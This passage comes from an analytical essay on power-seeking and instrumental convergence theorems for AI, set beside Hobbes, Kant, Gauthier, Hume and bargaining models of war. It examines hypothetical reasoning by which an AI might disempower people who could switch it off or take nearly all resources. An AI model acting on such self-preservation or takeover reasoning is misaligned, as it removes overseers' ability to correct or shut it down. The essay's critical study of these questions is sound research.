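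The region model makes much the same assumption. Each region's next state depends only on its present state and on what the agent does there, so the model treats other people as part of the environment. According to the paper, the model can handle other agents only if the agent can predict the results of its actions whether or not a region contains other agents. Regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources. A neighbour in one region therefore can't hear that the agent robbed someone in another and refuse to trade, unless the modeller adds this, for example by treating a good reputation as a resource that robbery uses up. Robbery would then no longer be a cheap lunch, because it would use up something the agent does not get back. The same is true if the victims can destroy part of the invading force. In either case the theorems would not apply, and the agent might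 have good reason to keep the peace.

Thorstad (2024) raises a different objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, that the results are unsurprising. An agent that does not care about humanity treats it badly, just as Thorstad, who does not care about the welfare of coffee beans, grinds them every morning. For agents that do care, the third theorem describes a trade-off of the kind every government makes when it moves resources from one region to another. Such a trade-off would be alarming if it were so lopsided that it permanently disempowered humanity, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that. The weights come from outside the model, so designers might give the human region a large one. This objection is partly right, but in the toy world a large weight would not stop the region from being remade, though it would protect it from being burned.

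### Ranking positions by power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent without the region model's specific assumptions about geography and resources. The agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events and ends at one of three or more possible outcomes. At any point, it has a set of lotteries available, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. Roughly, the agent has more power at points where a wider range of lotteries is available.

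The agent's goals are again random, under three conditions. No outcome is more likely than another to have a given utility, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the probability that the agent values every outcome equally is zero. Tarsney does not assume that the utilities are independent or evenly spread. He calls a ranking of positions weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher with probability 1. These comparisons must hold for every way of drawing goals that meets the conditions.

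He then tests four definitions of power:

| Position X gives more power than position Y if | Strongest form of convergence |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others besides | Strict |
| X extends the range of Y's lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| X offers all of Y's lotteries after some relabelling of the outcomes, and others besides | Weak |
| X extends the range of the relabelled lotteries in every direction | Strict |

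Several familiar convergent goals fit the first two definitions, with some idealisation. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually produce the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Money or energy may improve the agent's chances of success, whatever its goal.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has complained that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. If power means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. Tarsney answers that his results also bear on what an agent will risk for power. Shulman's inequality for war applies to the pursuit of power too. The better an agent's prospects under the existing order, the smaller the risk of failure it will accept. Institutions that offer an agent a good life within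 the law therefore reduce the temptation to take such risks, provided that the agent can satisfy its goals legally.

None of the four definitions can rank every pair of positions, and Tarsney proves that no convergent ranking could. His proof compares two kinds of control over four possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is easy to please, with one outcome worth 0 and the rest worth 1, gets an expected value of 1 from the first kind of control and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. We can't predict which kind of control an agent would choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

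This comparison has a political analogue that Tarsney does not draw. Constitutional rights and limits on government work somewhat like the power to strike out, because they protect people from the worst outcomes without giving anyone much ability to bring about the best. Someone who would be content in most possible societies therefore has reason to want such limits, while someone who thinks only one society is worth having has reason to prefer the power to impose it. If the analogy holds, whether an agent prefers limited government depends on its final goals.

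The prediction is most informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For any agent that maximises expected utility, no position is better than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. But in a world of many comparable agents, seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks convergence may then be of little use for predicting what agents will do.

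In Tarsney's sense, someone can have power without having power over others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that whoever first suggests different toppings gets them, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and will not defer, one person's ability to get an outcome depends at least partly on others' inability to stop it. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others would itself be convergent. Absolute power, by definition, includes the power to found a free republic or abolish it.

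### The biases of random desires

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses similar methods but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow gives a superintelligent agent randomly selected desires and asks which choices become more likely. He finds that the agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later, but he finds no bias towards the other goals on Bostrom's list.

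The four-outcome example illustrates the third bias, and a small calculation illustrates the first. In it, an agent chooses among two sure outcomes and a coin toss between two others, again with independent utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If chance made no difference, the agent would choose each of the three options a third of the time. But the value of the coin toss is an average of two utilities, and averages are less often extreme, so the toss is less likely to be the best option. The agent chooses it with probability 7/24, or about 29%, so the bias is small. With only one sure outcome, the bias disappears and the agent chooses the coin toss half the time.

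None of the three biases always favours the same political values. An agent that wants to leave less to chance may avoid war because its outcome is uncertain. But independent neighbours are also unpredictable, so subduing them might leave less to chance in the long run. An agent that wants to keep its desires may defend freedom of conscience for itself but censor anyone who might change its mind. Thorstad reports Gallow's point that disempowering humans could also remove options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. This favours keeping people around, but not necessarily letting them be free.

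Even the second bias is in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent could give up either a tyrannical or a liberal goal without being irrational.

The disagreement between Tarsney and Gallow is smaller than it appears. Both find that an agent with random goals is more likely to favour having more options, but they don't find that this bias settles what the agent will do in an ordinary situation where each choice has drawbacks. Gallow also assumes that the agent's desires are independent, so how much it values one possible world gives no information about how much it values a similar one. Real desires are rarely independent. Someone who enjoys one peaceful future will probably enjoy another that differs only in the weather. The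 example of the three nearly identical outcomes shows how much of the bias can disappear when desires are related in this way.

### From useful means to actual behaviour

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on convergence often conflate. The first is that certain means would help an agent reach a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue those means. The third is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. The first claim can therefore be true while the third is false. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*,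 thinks even the first claim needs more work, because it depends on an account of what promoting a goal means.

Thorstad's main target is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They measure a state's power by how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions, each of which gives every state a score. In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down for good. Each room contains several states the agent can move between, while shutdown is a single state. Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle the rewards. At least as many of the resulting assignments favour entering a room as favour shutting down.

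Thorstad replies that this result concerns staying switched on, which is far less than seeking conquest. He then replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem favours entering it over entering either room. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, engineers could make a machine safe by telling it about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that counting sheep in a thousand ways is much like being switched off, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent will do.

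Thorstad's last objection is that shuffling an agent's values does not show what the agent will do. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he puts on those two outcomes would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of shuffles that favour crime. But the extra options do not make him more likely to commit a crime, because he acts on the values he has, and his upbringing did not produce those by shuffling. Training does not produce a machine's goals by shuffling either.

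This weakens the theorems as grounds for alarm but doesn't make them grounds for reassurance. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent machine would need much less than perfect moral learning to see that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity. As part of his evidence that language models understand morality, he describes asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It answered no and gave sensible reasons. A good answer is evidence that a system understands why something is wrong, but it doesn't show what the system would do if it had something to gain.

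The objection about shuffling applies equally to the hopeful reading of convergence. A proof that most randomly chosen agents would respect property would reveal as little about a particular trained machine as a proof that most would steal.

### Does moral uncertainty lead to tolerance?

The models so far assume that the agent is certain of its goal. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suspected that this certainty was the source of the danger. He started from results in ethics showing that no consistent ranking of possible populations satisfies several attractive principles at once. The principles rank populations in a circle, where each is at least as good as the one before it and the first is at least as good as the last. Eckersley proposed that machines making important decisions should be uncertain about their objectives. He proved that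 if the circle has n steps, an agent that uses probabilities instead of a fixed ranking must give at least one principle a 1/n or greater chance of being violated.

That result is a theorem. His claims about tolerance are two conjectures, which he states without proof:

- Totalitarian convergence: powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective, one for which more is always better, will try to disempower other agents in all or almost all cases.
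- Pluralistic non-convergence: powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others, unless those others are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives.

He argued for the first conjecture by saying that almost any very specific objective will have opponents, and that removing their ability to act may be the rational response. He added that totalitarian movements have often rested on moral certainty. A footnote excludes objectives finely tuned to preserve all other agents, though he was unsure whether anyone could define such tuning. With that exclusion, the first conjecture is close to the region model's conclusion. It depends mostly on the agent being powerful, because an agent that is certain of its goal but likely to lose a war still has reason to avoid one.

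Uncertainty about ethics does not always make a rational agent tolerant. If the second conjecture were true, it would connect rationality to the liberal value of tolerance, because nobody is entitled to be sure about ethics.

Suppose an agent thinks the right goal is equally likely to be filling its valley with forest or filling it with houses. Choosing correctly is worth 1 and choosing wrongly is worth 0. If the agent acts today, it can expect 0.5. If it first seizes its neighbour's computers and uses them to work out the answer, it can expect 1. An agent that was already certain about forests would get 1 by planting today and would have no use for the computers. Here, uncertainty gives the agent a reason, worth 0.5, to disempower its neighbour. More generally, options are most valuable to an agent that doesn't yet know what it will want to do with them.

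There is also a conflict between the two conjectures. Suppose an agent gives probability q to objective U₁ and 1 − q to objective U₂, has nothing more to learn, and maximises expected utility. It will then act exactly like an agent that is certain of the single objective

qU₁ + (1 − q)U₂.

If that combined objective is open-ended and not specially tuned to protect others, the first conjecture predicts that the agent will disempower them and the second predicts that it will not.

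Eckersley could reply that his agents need not average their objectives in this way, since he also considers agents that treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. When such an agent cannot rank its options, he suggests, it might do nothing, ask for human supervision, choose at random, look for a clearly better action or, if very capable, do research to break the tie. An agent that stops and asks is easier for people to live with, but this tolerance comes from its rule for what to do in such cases. An equally uncertain agent with a rule that favours research could seek more computing power.

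Uncertainty about the right goal supports tolerance in some circumstances. If the neighbours know something about that goal that the agent can learn only while they are free to act and speak, subduing them would prevent it from learning this. The agent may also think it possible that other people's freedom matters in itself. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to seizing power being worth 2 and a 30% probability to it being a grave wrong worth −10. The expected value is 1.4 − 3, or −1.6, so the agent should refrain. This result depends on respect for freedom already being one of the moral views the agent was considering. An agent unsure whether to maximise paperclips or diamonds can be just as uncertain without having this reason for restraint.

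The exception in the second conjecture also covers more cases than it appears to. Agents that could switch a machine off threaten almost any objective it might have, since it can achieve little after it stops running. An uncertain machine that recognized this threat would fall under the exception, and the conjecture would then offer no protection to the people who could switch it off.

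## Deriving morality and government from self-interest

An agent that others could switch off has a reason to disempower them first, even if it wants nothing else from them. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes attributed much the same reasoning to people, but he thought it could also lead them to make peace. He assumed very little about their morals, and tried to derive peace, property, justice and government from their desire to stay alive in some comfort and their ability to work out what will help. If he succeeded, at least some political values follow from prudence alone.

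### From war to the laws of nature

Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others in the same danger. Everyone is therefore vulnerable but still hopes to get what they want. When two people want something that only one of them can have, they become enemies.

People also fight because they distrust each other. A farmer who has planted a good field has to expect his neighbours to join forces and take it, perhaps along with his freedom or his life. Hobbes says the farmer's most reasonable protection is to strike first and keep mastering other people until nobody can threaten him. Even someone who would be content with a small farm has to do this, because a few people enjoy conquest and would otherwise grow too strong to resist. Self-preservation therefore leads people to conquer others even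 when they aren't greedy, although Hobbes thought greed and the love of reputation made the fighting worse.

The resulting war need not involve constant fighting. Hobbes compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. While the threat of fighting lasts, nobody builds or trades much, because nobody can count on keeping the results. There is also no property, so people have only what they can get, for as long as they can keep it.

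Since everyone loses by this, reason suggests terms of peace, which Hobbes calls laws of nature. He says they are really theorems about what keeps people alive. Three of them carry most of the argument:

1. Seek peace while there is hope of it, and otherwise use every advantage of war.
2. Give up your right to everything if others will do the same, and be content with as much liberty against them as you would allow them against you.
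3. Keep your agreements.

Hobbes adds more than a dozen other laws, including gratitude, forgiveness and the use of impartial judges. One requires people to acknowledge each other as equals. He believed they were equal, but he argued that the law would hold even if they weren't. People who think themselves equal won't make peace on any other terms, so on his account the reason to treat them as equals is to avoid a fight.

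The list covers much of ordinary morality. Hobbes holds that the laws always oblige people to want peace, but oblige them to act accordingly only when others will too, because someone who kept every promise among people who kept none would make himself their prey.

Hobbes also distinguished complying with a norm from valuing what it protects. He called an action just if it broke no agreement, whatever the motive, but he called a person just only if that person cared about acting justly and did not merely follow their apparent advantage. He thought such people were too rare for a state to depend on, and wrote that "the passion to be reckoned upon is fear".

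### The Foole

*Leviathan* includes an opponent of this reasoning, whom Hobbes calls the Foole. Springborg (2010) notes in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King* that the character comes from the Psalms, where the fool says in his heart that there is no God. Hobbes's Foole says that there is no justice. He admits that people make agreements and call it unjust to break them, but asks why he should keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him, especially if the benefit would put him beyond the power of other people.

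Hobbes replies only for cases where the other side has already done its part or a government would enforce the deal. He first points out that a reckless act doesn't become wise because it happens to turn out well, so the Foole has to judge a betrayal by what he could have expected beforehand. Hobbes thinks the Foole should expect disaster, because nobody survives a general war without allies, and allies will not knowingly accept a man who thinks it reasonable to betray them. They might accept him by mistake, but he can't safely count on that. Hobbes says the same about seizing a throne, because the attempt will probably fail, and if it succeeds, others will learn to do the same.

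This is a good answer to a Foole who announces his views, and Hobbes does describe a man who "declares" them. It is less convincing against one who keeps quiet and cheats only when he is unlikely to be caught. If a betrayal gains him 20 whether or not anyone finds out, and exposure would lose him 100, he does better by betraying whenever the chance of exposure is below one in five. Hobbes could answer that people are bad at estimating such chances and that a mistake may be fatal. That makes promise-keeping a sensible rule for vulnerable people with poor information, but a better forecaster would need the rule less.

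The reply also depends on the Foole needing allies, so it gives a singleton no reason to keep its word.

### Why Hobbes's government is not liberal

Agreements without enforcement fail because whoever does his part first can't be sure the other will do the same. Political scientists now call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them could not be held to it later. Hobbes's solution is for everyone to agree with one another to hand over their power to one man or assembly, which can then punish anyone who breaks an agreement.

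Hobbes's sovereign makes no promise to the subjects, so they cannot accuse him of breaking one. In later chapters Hobbes denies them any right to depose or punish the sovereign and lets him decide which doctrines they may teach. Subjects can exclude one another from their property, but they cannot exclude the sovereign, who makes the rules of ownership. A conqueror who spares the defeated in return for obedience has the same authority as a ruler the people chose.

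Subjects keep a few liberties. Hobbes thought nobody could give up the right to resist a person who tries to kill them, because no benefit could make up for losing it. Where the law sets no rule, subjects can also buy and sell, choose a trade and bring up their children as they like, but the sovereign can change the law. Of the main liberal institutions, Hobbes's argument supports enforceable contracts and some security of property, but not elected government with limited powers. He allowed an assembly to rule, but its powers would be as unlimited as a king's.

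Hobbes reasoned that limits on a sovereign need a judge. If someone else can decide that the sovereign has gone too far and can enforce the decision, that person is the real sovereign. If nobody can enforce it, the dispute ends in war. John Locke objected a few decades later that people who fear polecats and foxes would be foolish to seek safety with a lion. His objection is strong, and it is also an argument from prudence. Whether self-interest favours limited government therefore depends on whether divided power can keep the peace, a factual question that the record of liberal states can help answer.

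Hobbes does not derive peace between states either. Kings have no common ruler, so they face each other like gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. He thought this caused less misery than war between individuals, because rulers at least protect their subjects' work.

### Kant's nation of devils

Immanuel Kant reached a more liberal conclusion in his essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that even a nation of devils could set up a state, provided they were intelligent, whereas some of his contemporaries thought a republic would work only for angels. Each devil wants laws to protect him but secretly wants to exempt himself from them. A constitution that made their selfish aims hold each other in check would lead them to behave in public as if they had no bad intentions, without making them morally better.

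Kant used "republic" to mean a state with equality before the law, representative government and a separation between those who make laws and those who carry them out. He thought republics would be slower to go to war, because citizens who have to approve a war will remember that they must fight in it, pay for it and repair the damage, while a king who treats the state as his property can go on enjoying his banquets and hunts.

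Kant claims only that intelligent devils could solve the problem, not that they will. Devils would have to design the constitution and serve as its judges and generals. The devil who commands the army wants to be exempt from the laws as much as any other devil does, and has a better chance of succeeding. Kant had written in a 1784 essay that man is an animal who needs a master, and that any master he finds will be another animal who needs one. A stable constitution would have to leave every official with more to lose than to gain from a coup, which is hard to arrange if one faction is stronger than all the others combined.

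It is also unclear why the devils' laws would protect everybody. A ruling class of devils could check each other's ambitions while keeping the others as slaves. Kant could reject that arrangement because he believed that every person has a right to freedom simply as a human being, but that is a moral premise the devils do not accept. His example makes it plausible that a lawful state can do without virtuous citizens, but gives less support to the idea that self-interest alone would make the state a republic with equal rights.

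### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that self-interested people can often keep agreements without a sovereign. Suppose two traders can each honour a bargain or cheat. Each gets 2/3 if both honour it and 1/3 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 1 and the victim gets 0. Whatever one trader does, the other does better by cheating, so two traders who always choose the most profitable action will both cheat and each get 1/3 instead of 2/3.

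Gauthier calls people who choose in this way straightforward maximisers. A constrained maximiser honours fair bargains, but only with people she expects to do the same. If everyone could see everyone else's character, constrained maximisers would get 2/3 from each other, while straightforward maximisers would get only 1/3 because nobody would cooperate with them. Someone who could choose a character on purely selfish grounds would therefore choose to be a constrained maximiser. Gauthier adds that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when cheating would gain more at that moment.

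He accepts that people are not transparent, and calls them translucent. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and let q be the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one. With the payoffs above and half the population constrained, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones only if p is more than three times q. If one person in ten is constrained, p has to be more than eleven times q. A few honest people among many cheats may therefore do badly even if they are fairly good judges of character.

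The obvious objection is that an agent would do even better by only appearing to be constrained. A convincing fake gets 1 from a trader who would have given an honest partner 2/3. Gauthier answers that people are not very good at hiding their characters and that honest people have good reason to get better at detecting cheats. That may be true of humans, who show emotions involuntarily and talk about one another's conduct, but it does not follow from rationality alone. An agent would gain more from honesty than humans do if it could let others inspect its motives, and less if it were better at deception.

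Derek Parfit questioned whether actions are rational just because they follow from a disposition that is rational to have. Someone known to carry out every threat, whatever the harm to himself, might usually get his way, so the disposition could be worth having. But if a threat failed, carrying it out could still be disastrous and irrational. If Gauthier's principle makes it rational to keep a promise even when doing so leaves the agent worse off, it seems to do the same for revenge. Omohundro's agent that displays a taste for retribution chose that disposition for the same reason that Gauthier's trader chose honesty.

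Another Canadian philosopher, Peter Danielson, turned Gauthier's characters into computer programs in *Artificial Morality* (1992). He added one that he called the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates with partners who would otherwise refuse to cooperate but exploits anyone who would cooperate regardless. In a population with some unconditional cooperators, it does better than a constrained maximiser, which cooperates with them.

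Gauthier also needed to explain who owns what before bargaining starts, since a robber who can count his loot as his own will get a better deal. He borrowed a condition from Locke, that nobody may improve his own position by making someone else's worse, and derived property rights from it. To show that the condition is rational, he tells a story about masters who free their slaves in return for a promise to go on serving, hoping to save the expense of whips and guards. Once free, the former slaves have no reason to keep a promise they accepted only under force. The story shows that a deal based on force may not survive without it, but it gives masters who can cheaply go on using force no reason to free anyone.

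Some conventions avoid this difficulty. In his 2009 slides on cooperation, Omohundro gives the example of driving on the right, where everyone needs a common rule but driving on the left would work equally well. People care much more about which property rules they live under, because some rules make them rich and others make them poor. Omohundro lists human rights and property rights among the values he wants future contracts to preserve, even against malicious or deceptive participants. He does not assume that any social contract will produce these rights.

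### People who cannot help or harm

David Hume considers what would happen if one side in the bargain had nothing to offer or threaten. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines creatures who live among us and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume concludes that we would be bound by humanity to treat them gently, but would owe them no justice. They could own nothing, because they would have to give up whatever we wanted.

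Hume drew this conclusion from his account of what justice is for. He thought people invented rules of property because goods and generosity are limited, and because everyone gains when everyone follows the rules. The rules would be pointless if goods were unlimited. They would also be pointless for the stronger side in dealings with creatures who could do nothing in return. Hume knew that people misjudge which creatures these are. He wrote that the great superiority of Europeans over American Indians had tempted the Europeans to throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity.

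Gauthier accepted much the same limit. He observed that humans benefit from horses without cooperating with them. He wrote that when two parties are unequal, one side may do best by coercing the other, and his theory gives that side no reason to stop. He recognised that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality of mutual advantage.

If norms come from advantage alone, they protect those who can help or harm the people who keep them. They also give the weak some protection. A baby's parents can retaliate, a weak person may have powerful friends or become powerful later, and robbing him might make others fear that they will be next. Each of these reasons still depends on someone who can respond, now or in the future. Self-interest alone gives no reason to protect a group without such defenders, however much its members can reason or suffer.

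This is a serious limit for liberal institutions, which are supposed to protect unpopular and powerless people. Hobbes's laws of nature include equality because he was writing about people among whom even the weakest could kill the strongest, for example while the strongest slept.

### Is ethics an attractor?

Some writers on AI think that sufficient intelligence would remove these exceptions. Waser (2008), in *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, argued that ethics is an attractor for intelligent behaviour, meaning a state that a system tends to move towards from a range of starting points. On this view, intelligent agents have so much to gain from trade and collaboration that they will drift towards ethical conduct. Waser (2008), in *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, restated the claim and added that people act unethically only because their foresight and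 intelligence fall short.

That is Hobbes's answer to the Foole without the premise of a state of war. It applies to a swindler who ends up in prison, but to extend it to one who dies rich and content, Waser would have to show that the swindler would have done better by his own standards had he been honest. Waser also proposed widening the definition of intelligence to include the desire to live and work with others in an inclusive community and to improve life for all. A machine that was intelligent in this sense would not endanger us, but only because the definition requires it to have good values. In another paper, *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser called for giving machines moral emotions that they could not modify, a precaution that would matter less if intelligence led to ethics by itself.

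The AI researcher Ben Goertzel examined the claim that November in a blog post, *Ethics as an Attractor* (Goertzel, 2008). He defined an ethics as a code that an agent is free to adopt or reject, and that leads it to benefit others in ways it knows it otherwise would not. He found it plausible that a society of roughly equal, flexible and intelligent agents would develop such a code if it almost had one already. He noted that this would make ethics an attractor but not necessarily the only one, so a society that started further from such a code might settle into something quite different.

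Goertzel saw no reason to expect the same result when some members are vastly more capable than others. To illustrate, he cited H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* and imagined a ruling class that recruits or kills every gifted member of the class below and expels its own less gifted members. After some generations the two classes would really differ in ability. The likely attractor would then be ethical behaviour within each class, with the upper class exploiting the lower.

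Waser replied in the comments that human slavery was a counterexample. He said slavery ended because it was less profitable in the long run than cooperation, not because the slaves revolted. Goertzel answered that slaves had never been much less capable than their masters, so the case did not test his argument. Waser's history is also doubtful. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman concluded in 1974 that slave plantations in the American South were profitable until the Civil War, and it took that war to end slavery there. Even if free labour makes a society richer, slaveholders may prefer a larger share of a poorer one.

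### Widening the self

A different response is to change what counts as self-interest. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that an agent should value an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how closely each of them is connected to it:

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ.

Here w is an individual's wellbeing, and c is the share of the agent's identity (such as its memories, values and relationships) that the individual carries. Parts of that identity that many others also carry count for less. Hendrycks developed the idea for AIs, which can be copied or merged, and extends it to people. On this view, a mother's care for her child is part of caring for herself. If her connectedness (c) is 0.5 to her child and 0.01 to a stranger, a benefit of 100 is worth 50 to her when the child receives it and 1 when the stranger does.

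The formula covers both pure egoism, with a c of 1 for oneself and 0 for everyone else, and complete impartiality, with a c of 1 for all. An agent could be equally effective with either setting. Hendrycks thinks the right setting lies in between and predicts that highly capable AIs will converge on caring about connected wellbeing. He reasons that a system that works well over long periods needs coherent priorities and some concern for whatever carries its aims forward. But a paperclip maximiser meets both conditions, because it would consistently pursue paperclips and protect its successors while caring nothing for people.

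Where the weights do favour people, they may leave out strangers rather than the group Hume described. A helpless friend would be safe, but a helpless stranger would be much less so. Hendrycks acknowledges that an AI that deals with millions of users in the same generic way would lose nothing of itself by destroying any one of them. He proposes letting AIs build up a private history with particular people. If that worked, it would give AIs a reason to be loyal to those people, which is narrower than respecting everybody's rights.

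### Respecting boundaries and caring about others

Hume's remark about gentle treatment points to a motive that does not depend on what the weak can do for us. In the essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is his name for a paperclip maximiser), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to identify this motive. He discusses a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine himself trapped in a computer run by extremely slow aliens whose society he disliked. Fridman could kill them all while escaping, and they couldn't stop him. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman, being nice, wouldn't simply slaughter them.

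Carlsmith suggests that a nice agent gives other agents' preferences some intrinsic weight. The aliens' desire to live is therefore a reason not to kill them, though other reasons can outweigh it. Having better goals than Clippy is not enough to make an agent nice. An agent that wanted only to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible would, like Clippy, have a reason to use the aliens' atoms.

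Liberal norms add boundaries within which people may do things that others consider a waste. Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their gardens. A liberal leaves them alone, as she would a stamp collector. A difference in taste doesn't justify crossing these boundaries, though serious harm does, such as torturing a child at home.

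An agent may respect such boundaries as a policy because doing so benefits it, or because it cares what the people inside them want. Carlsmith lists several practical benefits: secure boundaries save resources that conflict would waste, and free societies attract people, including the German scientists who worked on the American atomic bomb instead of for the Nazis. Between equals, agents with either motive behave in much the same way. They behave differently in Fridman's aliens example, because an agent that respects boundaries only for the benefits has no reason to continue once it can safely ignore everyone else.

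Caring about others doesn't guarantee liberal conduct either. A ruler who gave weight to everyone's preferences might still reorganise people's lives to satisfy more preferences overall. To treat the weak liberally, the strong must both care about them and be willing to let them make what the strong regard as mistakes. Liberal norms also leave much of morality open. If Carlsmith's sect lawfully acquired most of the universe and turned it into paperclips, it would violate nobody's rights, but he would consider the result a catastrophic waste.

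Carlsmith does not claim that many kinds of agent would converge on this ethic. He thinks people came to value it for its own sake partly because it had been useful to creatures of comparable power. In an October 2024 lecture, he also warned that competition rewards power, so an agent willing to give up some goodness for more power is more likely to win.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks the practical benefits could matter for AI. For a time, humans and AIs may have roughly comparable power, at least as far as either can tell, and each might gain by offering the other a fair share of the future. Such a bargain would face Hobbes's problem of who performs first. If one side expects to become much stronger, the other has to give up its advantage now in return for a promise it will not be able to enforce later.

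## Game-theoretic models of war, trade and property

Two sides that can't trust each other to keep one large promise may still be able to cooperate through a series of small ones. Game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to calculate when this works. The players keep the peace only when it serves their goals better than fighting, so the models help explain when players comply but don't determine what they value.

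### Dealing with the same partner again

Gauthier's two traders faced a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which selfish choices leave both players worse off than cooperation would. In a common version, each trader gets 3 points if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Traders who will meet only once have no selfish reason to be honest.

Suppose instead that they meet every week, and that each follows a simple rule: be honest until the other cheats, then cheat for ever. Let w be the weight a trader gives to next week's payoff compared with this week's, so that a payoff in two weeks' time counts for w², and so on. Permanent honesty is then worth

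3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

A trader who cheats this week gets 5 now and 1 in every later week, which is worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Honesty is at least as good if

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At a weight of 0.9, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14. At 0.4, honesty is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the traders stop cooperating. The weight reflects both the trader's patience and the chance that the trading will continue next week. A perfectly patient trader who thinks his partner has a 60% chance of going out of business by next week has a weight of 0.4 and will cheat.

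Hobbes's Foole hoped to cheat without anyone noticing. Suppose the partner notices an act of cheating with probability m. One secret betrayal gains 2 now and risks losing 2 in every later week, so honesty pays if

mw/(1 − w) ≥ 1.

A trader who gives the future a weight of 0.9 will be honest if the chance of detection is at least one in nine. At a weight of 0.6, the chance must be at least two in three. Patient agents therefore need less policing than impatient ones.

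Honesty can last when this condition holds, but it isn't guaranteed. If each trader expects the other to cheat every week, both will cheat, since neither can do better by being honest alone. The argument also needs the game to have no known end. In a known final week, both traders cheat because neither can retaliate later. Cheating the week before then puts no future honesty at risk, so both cheat that week too, and so on back to the first week. In slides for his 2009 talk on cooperation, Omohundro cites a result, which he credits to the game theorist Robert Aumann, that agents with limited reasoning ability can cooperate even when the end is known. Better reasoning would make cooperation harder in this case, which is awkward for the view that intelligence leads to peace.

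The arithmetic applies to collusion as well as honest trade. Omohundro's slides mention frequent-flier schemes, which lock in customers and so let rival airlines all raise their prices. Two empires can likewise enforce an agreement to divide a weaker country by threatening to stop cooperating.

### Bargaining instead of fighting

Only a victim who survives can retaliate. For conflicts that might destroy one side, political scientists more often use a model James Fearon published in 1995. He asked why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided between them.

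Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100. The stronger side has a 70% chance of winning it in a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The stronger side can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from war, so it prefers any peaceful split that gives it more than 60. The weaker side can expect 30 − 10 = 20, so it prefers any split that gives the stronger side less than 80. Both sides therefore do better than war under any split that gives the stronger side between 60 and 80. That range is 20 wide because the two sides would lose a combined 20 by fighting.

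This is an argument for peace but not for respecting property. If each side started with half of the 100, the stronger side would rather fight than accept that split. To keep the peace, the weaker side would have to hand over at least 10 of its 50.

The weaker side gets much worse terms as the balance of power tips against it. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 units, and the stronger side has a 99% chance of winning them all in a war that would lose it 0.5 units and its opponent 1. The stronger side can expect 98.5 from war, while the weaker side can expect nothing. War is still wasteful, and both sides can avoid it by agreeing to any split that gives the stronger side between 98.5 and 100, but this leaves the weaker side with at most 1.5. A very powerful AI might never go to war with humanity and still end up with nearly everything.

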